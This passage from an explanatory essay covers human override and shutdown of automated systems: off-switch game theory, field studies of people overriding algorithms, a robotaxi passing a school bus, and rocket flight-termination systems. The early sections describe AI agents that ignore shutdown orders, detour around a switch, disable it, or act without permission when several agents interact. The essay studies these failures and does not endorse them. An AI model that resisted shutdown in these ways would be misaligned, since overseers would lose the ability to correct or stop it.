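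One reply is that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake. Neth accepts this if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable, but points out that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers the need to get such things right. What people value is hard to specify, and the hope was that a robot uncertain about those values would defer anyway. If misleading answers are possible, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about human preferences, which are presumably just as hard to specify. In a more serious example adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI is confident in a plan to halt climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and goes ahead without asking.

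Neth's other objection is that an agent may not want the information. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximises average value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the exact rules of probability. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may refuse free evidence because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance that it will update wrongly. Neth argues that any such chance makes it rational to refuse free information in at least one situation. This means that a realistic agent is not guaranteed to accept free information, but it does not show how often the agent would refuse. The objection about misleading answers matters more in practice, because people often give them.

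A system may also underestimate how reliable people are. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider the common practice of training language models on people's choices between two answers. A person who finds the two impossible to compare but has to pick one may pick differently on different days. The system then has evidence that she is irrational, which is a reason to defer to her less, although she was inconsistent only because she could not answer "neither". They also prove that a robot will stay under the supervision of a person with limited rationality only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she values, rather than relying on a single best guess.

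Carey shows that uncertainty about a person's values does not make a system defer to her if every possibility it considers favours the same action. In one of his scenarios, a system can take a safe option worth 1 point or a risky one worth either +2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates the risky option as worth either +2 or +54. The faulty system is still uncertain about the person's values, but both values it considers make the risky option look better than the safe one. It therefore ignores any instruction from her to do otherwise, including an order to shut down.

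The sign error coincides with the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions she gives. The figures are invented, but programmers do make sign errors, and the usual proofs of deference assume they haven't made any.

### The price of asking

In the worked example, the drone asks one question about one delivery. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens over a longer series of decisions. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, and CIRL is the framework of shared goals that the off-switch game is based on.

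A household robot might ask whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. If each question carried a penalty of a tenth of a point, asking before every step of a 100-step task would add up to 10 points. A robot that takes this penalty into account will sometimes act on an uncertain estimate without asking.

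Asking about a whole plan at once would mean fewer interruptions, but people make more errors because long, conditional plans are harder to judge than single actions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats this trade-off as an allocation problem, in which the designer has to decide when to use a limited supply of human oversight.

Repeated interaction can also give a robot a reason to ignore a shutdown order. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad one in the first round, and the person tells it to shut off. If the game had only one round, it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing for a moment and then propose the other action. Freedman and Gleave's simple remedy is to give the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If she still chooses "shut off", the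 robot can conclude that nothing else it might propose is worth doing. Herrmann similarly argued for a quick, temporary intervention alongside the emergency stop, but his reason was the operator's convenience.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related gap in their model, in which the robot can learn about U only from how the person uses the switch. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

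Freedman and Gleave are fairly relaxed about these failures. The robots in their examples that broke the strict definition of corrigibility mostly paused, did nothing or asked again, and were unlikely to go ahead with the proposal the person had just rejected. Her refusal still prevented the immediate harm. That reassurance depends on the robot's calculations being sound, and Carey's faulty system shows that they may not be.

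### Several systems at once

Agrawal and colleagues derived their threshold as a step towards finding out whether systems that each defer when alone will still defer when they work side by side. Their main example has two AI agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth +0.48 and the other agent's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the joint value is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager's irrationality is 1, so an agent on its own defers if the mean value it expects from its campaign is at most 0.5, and both agents meet that condition.

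Each cell below gives the value that agent 1 expects, followed by the value that agent 2 expects.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48). But if both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign without permission. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 if it keeps waiting and 0.10 if it launches too, so it launches. This leaves agent 1 expecting −0.10, but going back to waiting would lower that to −0.18. Neither agent can do better by changing course alone, and both expect less than they did when both were waiting.

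Each agent acts early to prevent the manager from choosing to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

The problem disappears if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution is then the same whether the first agent acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out of the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that under this condition, any number of agents that defer when alone will also defer as a group. Small departures from the condition can break this result. If an agent's action has a mean value of 0.4 and the two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15, the action adds 0.55 when the other agent acts. This is over the threshold of 0.5, so the agent stops waiting.

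Agrawal and colleagues report that group failures also appeared with several other ways of combining values, and they regard such failures as the norm. But their agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and do not revise their beliefs, and the advertising agents start very close to the threshold. The example is therefore better evidence that the failure is possible than that it is frequent. Fleet operators could still check whether the combined value of their drones' actions is close to the sum of the separate values. The values of deliveries to two distant streets roughly add up, so tests on one drone should carry over. When two drones are due to descend into the same garden, the values do not add up, and a company would have to test the drones together.

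### When the system is confident and wrong

All these results describe when a system would choose to wait based on its own estimates. The drone above the dark patch could have a flaw in its image software that puts the chance of shade at 99.9% when the true figure is still 70%. The operator errs 5% of the time. The drone calculates that going ahead is worth 9.97 points and waiting is worth about 9.49, so it goes ahead. At the true figure of 70%, going ahead is worth 1 point and waiting is worth 6.35. The drone follows the rule correctly but loses more than five points per delivery, and it does so in the very cases where the operator's knowledge is most valuable.

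Making the drone more uncertain would help only if its designers knew where its estimates were wrong. A more basic problem, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, is that the off-switch result applies to an AI that is already trying to do what is best for the person, and building such an AI is an unsolved problem.

Carey's scenario shows the value of a true override. Suppose the system has to obey a shutdown order whatever it calculates. The person tells it to take the safe option and orders a shutdown if it heads for the risky one instead. A working system earns 1 point and a faulty one is shut down and earns 0, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Without the override, no set of instructions could bring the average above zero.

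The gain disappears if the system can avoid the point at which the order would reach it. Carey adds a route around that point, and the faulty system takes it. He then tries rewarding the system on shutdown with the points it would have expected from continuing. With this change, the system stays within reach of the switch if the detour would lose it 0.01 points, but takes the detour if it would gain 0.01 points. A delivery drone cannot plan a way around a separate circuit that cuts its motors, but a more capable system might, so some researchers also want to build acceptance of the override into the system's goals.

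One approach is to rank obedience strictly above the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a shutdown order. Benavoli and colleagues propose this kind of priority. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits an agent's goal into five scores and ranks them, placing deference and keeping the switch usable above task reward. The paper proves that such an agent defers in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. In the File Deletion Game, however, an assistant that always put deference first would wait every time and average 1 point instead of 1.75.

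An operator may find that loss worth accepting, since the 1.75 depends on the assistant being right about its code. But a ranking is part of the system's software, and it works only if the system recognises the order as a shutdown order and the programmers have put the scores in the right sequence. A stop command on a separate circuit works regardless of what the drone has calculated about the pond.

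## How often are operators right when they override?

The examples above used invented operator error rates, but researchers have measured how well people override algorithms in hiring offices, shops, courts and a child-welfare hotline. In each setting, a person sees a recommendation and may reject it. Overrides in hiring, shops and courts made results worse on average, although some people outperformed the algorithm and overrides improved some types of decision. At the hotline, staff caught many of the software's errors.

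### Hiring managers and shop merchants

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. New workers stayed about 25% longer after the firms introduced the test, so it contained useful information. The gain is large because the median worker leaves after 99 days, and the first several weeks are paid training.

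With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions had worse hires, though they should have had better ones if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time.

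The firms could not observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, but they hired some of them in a later month. Among applicants whom a manager had first passed over for a red one, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer, but that difference is too uncertain to rely on. Hoffman and colleagues had no record of job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where a green applicant turned the job down. But the result held when they looked only at pools with at least as many greens as vacancies. They also found no evidence that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity, which some of the firms measured as output per hour.

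Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* describes a randomised experiment at a car parts retailer. Software flagged products for removal from stores, and merchants could overrule it. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the stores and the merchant in the rest, so it could compare both choices for the same product. The merchants' overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. Growing products have short sales histories, so the merchants' own knowledge probably helped more with them.

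### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

Courts do not usually randomise in this way, and a judge's decision often prevents researchers from observing the evidence needed to assess it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges had to release or detain each defendant before trial, and the law allowed them to consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

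If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have committed misconduct. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm would also have released 80, but the judge detained ten of those people. If nine of the other 70 committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would be 11% (9/80) if none of the ten would have done so and 24% (19/80) if all of them would have, so the judge may have done better or worse than the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues made these best-case and worst-case assumptions about their data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

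Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which assigned cases almost at random among the judges working at a given time. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants. If one judge had released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would have approximated the rate for the whole group. No judge did, but release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, so they fitted a line through the 62 judges' results and extended it to a 100% release rate. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated the procedure for defendants below each risk score to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at any release rate.

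Each judge could then be compared with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants' risk in the same order scores the same on this measure. Judges score better or worse than the algorithm only if they rank defendants differently.

At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to a defendant misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 10% of the judges beat the algorithm and 90% did worse, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. The 69% figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% figure is more robust. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used best and worst cases for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

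These percentages count judges, so they do not mean that 90% of overrides were wrong. But the judges' choices were poor overall, as they seem to have detained safer people than they released. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the 17% they detained would have had a rate of only about 9% if released, though the margin of error is wide.

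### Knowledge or noise?

A judge may override an algorithm because she has relevant information that it lacks, because she misreads information they share, or because of bias or mood. To separate these causes, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the information the algorithm used. The model reproduces the judges' habits but leaves out anything else they noticed in a particular case. If the judges' real decisions turn out better than the model's, they are probably using relevant private information, whereas worse results mean they are adding noise.

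The better-performing judges did better than the model of their own habits, and the others did worse than theirs. The two models performed almost identically, and the two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so the difference seems to come from how the judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues had sorted the judges by performance, so luck could explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the differences in performance persisted. When a judge's first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the second half was, on average, 0.69 points above it.

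The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact was a strong sign of risk. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After they heard a case in which an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Neither experience nor a law degree predicted which group a judge belonged to.

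### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of whether people notice when an algorithm is wrong. Staff at the county's hotline decide whether to investigate reports that a child is being abused or neglected. From August 2016 a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and they needed a supervisor's approval to turn away the highest-risk cases. The fault made the tool read some of a family's records as zero, so it sometimes showed the wrong score, though usually one close to the correct score.

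De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced. When the tool displayed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Among the investigated cases, social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of those the tool had scored too low and 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had recognised real need.

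Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool required a supervisor's approval not to investigate some cases. Staff investigated 66% of all such cases, and 57% of those for which the tool required approval by mistake. They may have had good reasons to investigate some of the mistakenly flagged cases, since the correct score is only another prediction. For the same reason, agreement with the correct score does not prove that a decision was right.

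De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that hotline staff could still hear the call and look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. The captain of Qantas flight 72 similarly flew by instruments that did not depend on the faulty unit. The hotline staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and staff who start later may not develop the same skill.

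### How people combine their knowledge with a machine's

People with useful private information may fail to recognise when it matters. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked participants in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 and a shopkeeper predicts 140. Her prediction may be correct if she knows about a street festival, but the algorithm's may be correct if she is only guessing. Averaging the two gives 120, which is wrong by 20 in either case. In the experiment, giving the algorithm the same weight regardless of private information increased prediction error by 20% to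 61%.

Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an operator starts with even odds that a garden is clear or occupied. A drone's camera picture favors clear by four to one, and a customer's phone call favors occupied by ten to one, so the chance that the garden is clear is 4/14, or 29%. The software then reports that the garden is clear, based on the same picture. The report adds no new evidence, but an operator who treats it as independent multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16/26, or 62%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that even an AI signal with some new information can worsen a person's decisions if the person ignores its overlap with what they already know.

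Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists neglected this overlap and gave too little weight to the AI's information compared with their own. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. In a later study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) similarly found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's prediction brought almost no further benefit. The researchers attributed people's weak response to the AI mainly to overconfidence in their own information.

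Such a policy relies on the AI being confident only when it is likely to be right. It would not have helped with a drone whose faulty image software classified a pond as shade with 99.9% confidence.

### The Austin school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had stopped to pick up children. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to wait while a bus displays its stop signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop.

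After three cars had passed a school bus, a Waymo robotaxi sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance staff, who answer questions from vehicles that continue to drive themselves. Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The robotaxi then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

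The software had correctly chosen to wait, but the robotaxi deferred to the agent's mistaken answer. The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March, does not establish why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The robotaxis had made the same error before. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo said in December that a software issue had contributed to vehicles slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on, and it recalled 3,067 vehicles for an update. Getting a second opinion from an operator was therefore a reasonable precaution, but it works only if the operator is reliable enough.

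An agent's answer may need to be very reliable. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, 900 buses have active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 45 of them and correctly answer "No" for 95 of the other 100. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or 32%, would send the car past a bus with its signals on. The table gives the same calculation for other invented figures, assuming that the software's estimate is accurate and that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the software's.

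| Software's estimate that signals are active | "No" is wrong if agents err 1% of the time | If they err 5% | If they err 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% | 92% |

If a car's own evidence strongly suggests that the signals are on, one agent's "No" should not be enough to release it. Waymo could keep the car stopped until a second agent agrees or the bus pulls in its stop arms. A "Yes" doesn't need this check, because a wrong one only delays the car.

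A single case is not enough to estimate how often remote agents are wrong. Investigators do not examine correct answers, and many wrong ones may go unnoticed. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses have cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally.

### Designing for better overrides

An operator needs to see the evidence behind a machine's proposal. When Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which facts the algorithm took into account, participants could tell which of their own facts it lacked, and prediction error fell by 25%, even though the algorithm's workings stayed hidden. In another experiment, error fell by 34% when people were encouraged to adjust the algorithm's figure using only their private information, instead of averaging that figure with their own guess. A drone operator's screen could likewise show that the software used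 the camera and the map but had no information about the customer's call.

More information does not always help. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an algorithm that chooses which facts to show a person, and finds that it must weigh how informative a fact is against how badly the person is likely to misread it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) also studies algorithms that show only some facts, and treats how people interpret them as part of the design problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether the hotline's tool should have displayed its inputs. Staff might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records.

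A recommendation can also influence people independently of the evidence behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, perhaps because it changed the consequences judges faced for making them. A company that wants an operator's independent opinion should therefore ask for it before showing the software's recommendation.

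The operator has to be able to answer the question from what is on the screen. Answering "Does this bus have active signals?" takes a clear, current view of the lights and stop arms, so it is a poor question when the picture is dark or delayed. The operator should be able to answer "I can't tell", and the car should then stay where it is. Operators also need a way to send facts they weren't asked for, such as that a customer has called about children in the garden.

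Companies should also record every override, including the machine's proposed action, what the operator could see, the operator's reason and what happened next. They need similar records of cases where operators did not intervene, or they will miss the times when someone should have. To score operators fairly, they could follow the bail study. If an operator stops 20 drone flights in a month, the company can compare them with the 20 flights that the software ranked as most dangerous. Because both groups are the same size, this does not penalize an operator merely for being cautious.

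It is hard to tell whether an override was right because it prevents the outcome that would have shown this. If an operator turns a drone back from a garden where children have been reported, nobody knows for certain whether it would have hit anyone. A company can't send drones towards children at random to find out, but it can replay recorded flights in a simulator or check afterwards whether the reported hazard was there. Sometimes other data show whether the override was needed. Safety officers ended the Electron rocket's first flight in 2017, and a second record showed that it had been on course.

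Scores for individual operators will often be unreliable. Angelova and colleagues included only judges with at least 100 cases and still found most estimates too imprecise to rate an individual judge. An operator who overrides a dozen times a year would have to be assessed together with colleagues, or through simulator tests. Pressure alone is unlikely to improve operators' decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

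### From recommendations to moving machines

Bail judges and hiring managers predict how someone will behave over months, whereas an operator more often has to determine what is happening now, such as whether a school bus's stop arm is out or a child is on the lawn. People are probably better at this than at forecasting, particularly if they have a source of information that the machine lacks. The finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm is therefore a poor guide to how often a drone operator would be wrong about whether children are in a garden.

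Operators' typical mistake may also be different. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on people who ignore algorithms mostly concerns forecasts, while much of the research on people who trust machines too readily comes from aircraft cockpits and other diagnostic work. A judge makes a decision in every case, whereas an operator may watch hundreds of uneventful flights before one needs attention, and then have only seconds to act. None of the four field studies measured whether people noticed a problem in time, so their results apply best to an operator who has been asked a question and has time to answer it, as in Austin.

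Whether an override is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the bail study, a wrongful detention and a wrongful release both do serious harm. Needlessly stopping a delivery drone may do very little harm, so a stop can be worthwhile even when danger is unlikely, and an operator can be wrong most of the time and still do good. If each stop loses 1 point and preventing an accident saves 50, then 20 stops, of which only one was necessary, lose 20 points and save 50. If the operator could only destroy machines worth 40 points each, the same 20 decisions would lose 800 points and save 50.

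## When should a system be destroyed, and who should decide?

Destruction is the one override an operator can't reverse, so it makes sense only when a machine threatens to do much more harm than its own loss would. The clearest case is a rocket that veers off course soon after launch, because it can't stop in the air, usually can't fly home, and may be carrying tonnes of fuel towards a town. Launch ranges, the organisations that run and guard rocket flights, have therefore relied on destruct systems since the start of the space age. For most of that time a person gave the command, but on the main US ranges a computer aboard the rocket now does.

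### Destruction by radio command

With commanded destruct, a safety officer on the ground watches where the rocket is and, more importantly, where it would land. According to NASA, officers follow every stage of the flight using ground-based tracking equipment and telemetry, the measurements the rocket sends down by radio. A computer uses the rocket's position and velocity to continually predict where the pieces would fall if the flight ended at that moment. This predicted impact point helps the officer decide whether and when to end the flight, as Roberts (2018) explained in *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone*.

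Before launch, safety analysts draw limit lines around the places that need protection. If the impact point is about to cross a line, the officer sends a coded radio command to a receiver on the rocket. On many rockets the receiver sets off explosive charges that break the vehicle apart. On others it shuts down the engines, as on Rocket Lab's Electron, a small satellite launcher, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). Shutting down the engines stops the impact point from moving, because the rocket then falls. Charges also release the fuel high up, so that a full tank does not hit the ground.

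The officer has to act well before the impact point reaches the protected area. Suppose a rocket is 100 kilometres up and climbing at 1 kilometre per second when a fault turns its thrust sideways, towards a coast. If the engine stopped then, the rocket would take about 277 seconds to come down, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. If the engine adds 20 metres per second of sideways speed every second, each second of thrust moves the impact point 20 × 277 metres, or about 5.5 kilometres, closer to the coast.

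Suppose 4 seconds pass between the fault and the end of thrust, while the data travel to the ground, the screen updates, the officer decides and the command goes back up. The impact point moves 22 kilometres in that time, so the officer's limit line must be at least 22 kilometres out to sea. In Gifford's *New automated system ensures launch safety*, Colonel Andy Wulfestieg, then chief of safety at the Vandenberg range in California, listed the same delays, along with the need for a line of sight to the rocket. Planners had to allow for them with conservative assumptions, which ruled out some safe flights.

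### Destruction by an onboard computer

The replacement is the Autonomous Flight Safety System (AFSS), which triggers destruction automatically. According to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*, it flew on several launches as a "shadow" backup before it became the main destruct system on a SpaceX Falcon 9 in February 2017.

People still make the important choices, but they make them before launch. Range staff write the mission rules, which depend on the planned trajectory, the launch's objectives and what the rocket can do. Engineers put the rules into a data file, the mission data load, which they must test before installing it in the units on the rocket. The U.S. Space Force's *Flight Termination System* page, a portal for launch companies, lists a validation campaign for the data load with its own timeline and test cases.

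The unit receives the rocket's position, velocity, acceleration and attitude (the direction it points) from satellite navigation and from inertial sensors, which measure motion without an outside signal. It runs a safety script, a fixed series of checks repeated throughout the flight, which compares the rocket's path and other measurements with the limits in the data load. Some rules cover equipment failures, so a rocket may destroy itself because something on board has broken, even if it has not crossed a boundary.

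Flight termination software orders a rocket's destruction if the rocket veers off course and cannot correct itself, according to the U.S. Space Force's *New flight termination system improves launch tempo*. Rule writers can therefore allow time for recovery. The safe waiting period depends on how far the impact point is from the nearest limit line and how fast it can move. If it is 44 kilometres away and can move by at most 5.5 kilometres per second, it cannot reach the line for 8 seconds, so the termination unit can wait nearly that long even if it has lost all its navigation data. If good data return in time and show the impact point inside the lines, the flight continues. Otherwise the unit sends its destruct output, the electrical signal that fires the charges or shuts down the engines.

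Wulfestieg told Gifford that the range's command transmitters cannot terminate a rocket on an AFSS launch. Safety staff have a display to watch on launch day, but not the override their predecessors had.

The Space Force required companies that launch from its Eastern and Western Ranges, at Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California, to switch to an autonomous flight safety system (AFSS) by 1 October 2025, citing resilience, lower costs and the need for more launches. Commanded destruct remains in use elsewhere. At the end of 2025 the other US armed services had not yet adopted the autonomous system for their weapons tests and still used older line-of-sight equipment. Rockets that carry people can use an autonomous system, but NASA adds requirements for crew safety and certifies each flight separately, according to its *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software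 in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024).

### The case for removing the officer

The main safety argument for the onboard unit is speed. If it needs 0.2 seconds where the officer's chain needed 4, the impact point in the example above moves 1.1 kilometres instead of 22 before the thrust ends, so the limit line can be much closer to the coast. NASA lists wider launch windows and smaller areas closed to boats and aircraft among the benefits.

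Bob Cabana, who commanded space shuttle missions and later ran NASA's Kennedy Space Center, pointed out that delay can also lead someone to destroy a good rocket. When a rocket nears the edge of its permitted corridor, a person may terminate its flight even though it is already steering back towards the middle. A fast enough computer can detect that the guidance system is correcting the error and let the rocket continue.

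Using the same invented figures, suppose the impact point is 15 kilometres from the coast and drifting towards it at 5.5 kilometres per second, but the guidance system is bringing the drift steadily to zero over the next 4 seconds. The impact point will travel another 11 kilometres and stop 4 kilometres short. An officer who needs 22 kilometres of room would already have sent the command, while a unit that needs 1.1 kilometres would never send it. The rocket is lost, through no error of judgement, because the officer has to act on a forecast 4 seconds ahead and can't safely assume that the correction will work.

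An onboard unit also keeps working after the rocket has gone over the horizon, can handle several vehicles at once, and needs less equipment. SpaceX planned to land two Falcon Heavy boosters in Florida simultaneously, which Spaceflight Now noted could overwhelm a manual system. General Stephen Purdy, who then commanded the Florida range, estimated in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* that a launch involves some 16 range systems with commanded destruct and about five with an autonomous system.

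The drawback of an AFSS is that it cannot use anything people learn after launch. Suppose a fishing boat's radio has failed, and the boat drifts into the closed area just after lift-off, where a patrol aircraft spots it. With commanded destruct, an officer who has to end the flight could send the command a few seconds earlier or later so that the wreckage falls away from the boat. An AFSS could not make that adjustment, because it relies on the map loaded before launch.

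Officers have also dealt with situations that a rule writer might not think of. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, its two boosters kept flying, and a range safety officer destroyed them by remote control. Designers can now write a rule for that situation, but they can't write one for a situation they haven't foreseen.

For uncrewed rockets this loss is probably small. The decision depends almost entirely on where the rocket will fall, which its own sensors measure better than a person can. The flight lasts minutes, and anybody who learns of a problem before lift-off can hold the launch. An officer's private information would matter more for a machine that flew for hours among people, or whose target might turn out to be wrong.

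Cabana recalled that shuttle astronauts used to visit the officers who would push the destruct button and show them pictures of their children. He still thought that an automated system, "if done correctly", would be safer and more reliable than a person. That condition matters because a false alarm on a crewed rocket endangers people whom a careful officer might have spared.

### The Electron flight of 2017

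The first Electron rocket lifted off from New Zealand's Mahia Peninsula on 25 May 2017. About four minutes later, when it was 224 kilometres up and on its second stage, it disappeared from the safety officers' screens. They followed their procedure and sent the command that shut down its engine. Telemetry later confirmed that the rocket had been on course for orbit.

The fault was in a device on the ground that turned the rocket's radio signals into position data for the officers. According to Rocket Lab's account in SpaceNews, a contractor had not switched on forward error correction, which adds redundant data to a transmission so that the receiver can repair damaged bits. Without it, much of the position data became useless, and the officers reached a "data loss time out". Rocket Lab's own equipment did not have the same loss. When engineers played the recorded radio signal through a correctly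 configured device, the problem went away.

In Spaceflight Now's *Rocket Lab finishes test flight inquiry, plans second launch later this year* (2017), Beck said the officers had no other option once the rocket had vanished from their console. He was right about the rule they were following. A rocket that breaks up may stop transmitting, and an officer who waits for proof that a silent rocket is dangerous may not get it before the rocket lands.

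A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a second source of data would have helped. Suppose 5% of first flights have gone dangerously wrong by this point, and that the data vanish in half of those cases but on only 2% of healthy flights. When the data vanish, the chance that the rocket is in trouble is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.019), or 57%, and destroying it is reasonable. If a separate tracker that is right 99% of the time shows a normal flight, the chance of trouble falls to about 1.3%.

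A destruct decision should draw on at least two sources of data that do not pass through the same equipment, and the loss of one should prompt a check of the other. The officers could have received the raw data from Rocket Lab's receivers on their own screen, without relying on the launch company's opinion, which would be a poor safeguard because the company wants to save its rocket.

The flight also shows why a range should rehearse with the actual equipment in its launch-day settings. Engineers found the fault afterwards by replaying a real signal. A rehearsal with a deliberately noisy signal might have revealed it before the flight, but a clean test signal might have passed because it would have needed no error correction.

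An AFSS would have avoided this failure, since it does not need ground equipment to locate the rocket. Electron has since flown with one. Its first US launch, in January 2023, used a unit that NASA had developed for any launch company to adopt. But an engineer can also make a mistake in a mission data load, and nobody can correct it after lift-off, so the validation campaign has to catch errors like the incorrect tick box.

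On the lost flight, Rocket Lab's termination system only stopped the engine. The rest of the vehicle carried on with the tasks it would have performed in orbit, so the company could still test them. Explosive charges would have prevented those tests.

### The Fire Scout's self-destruct countdown

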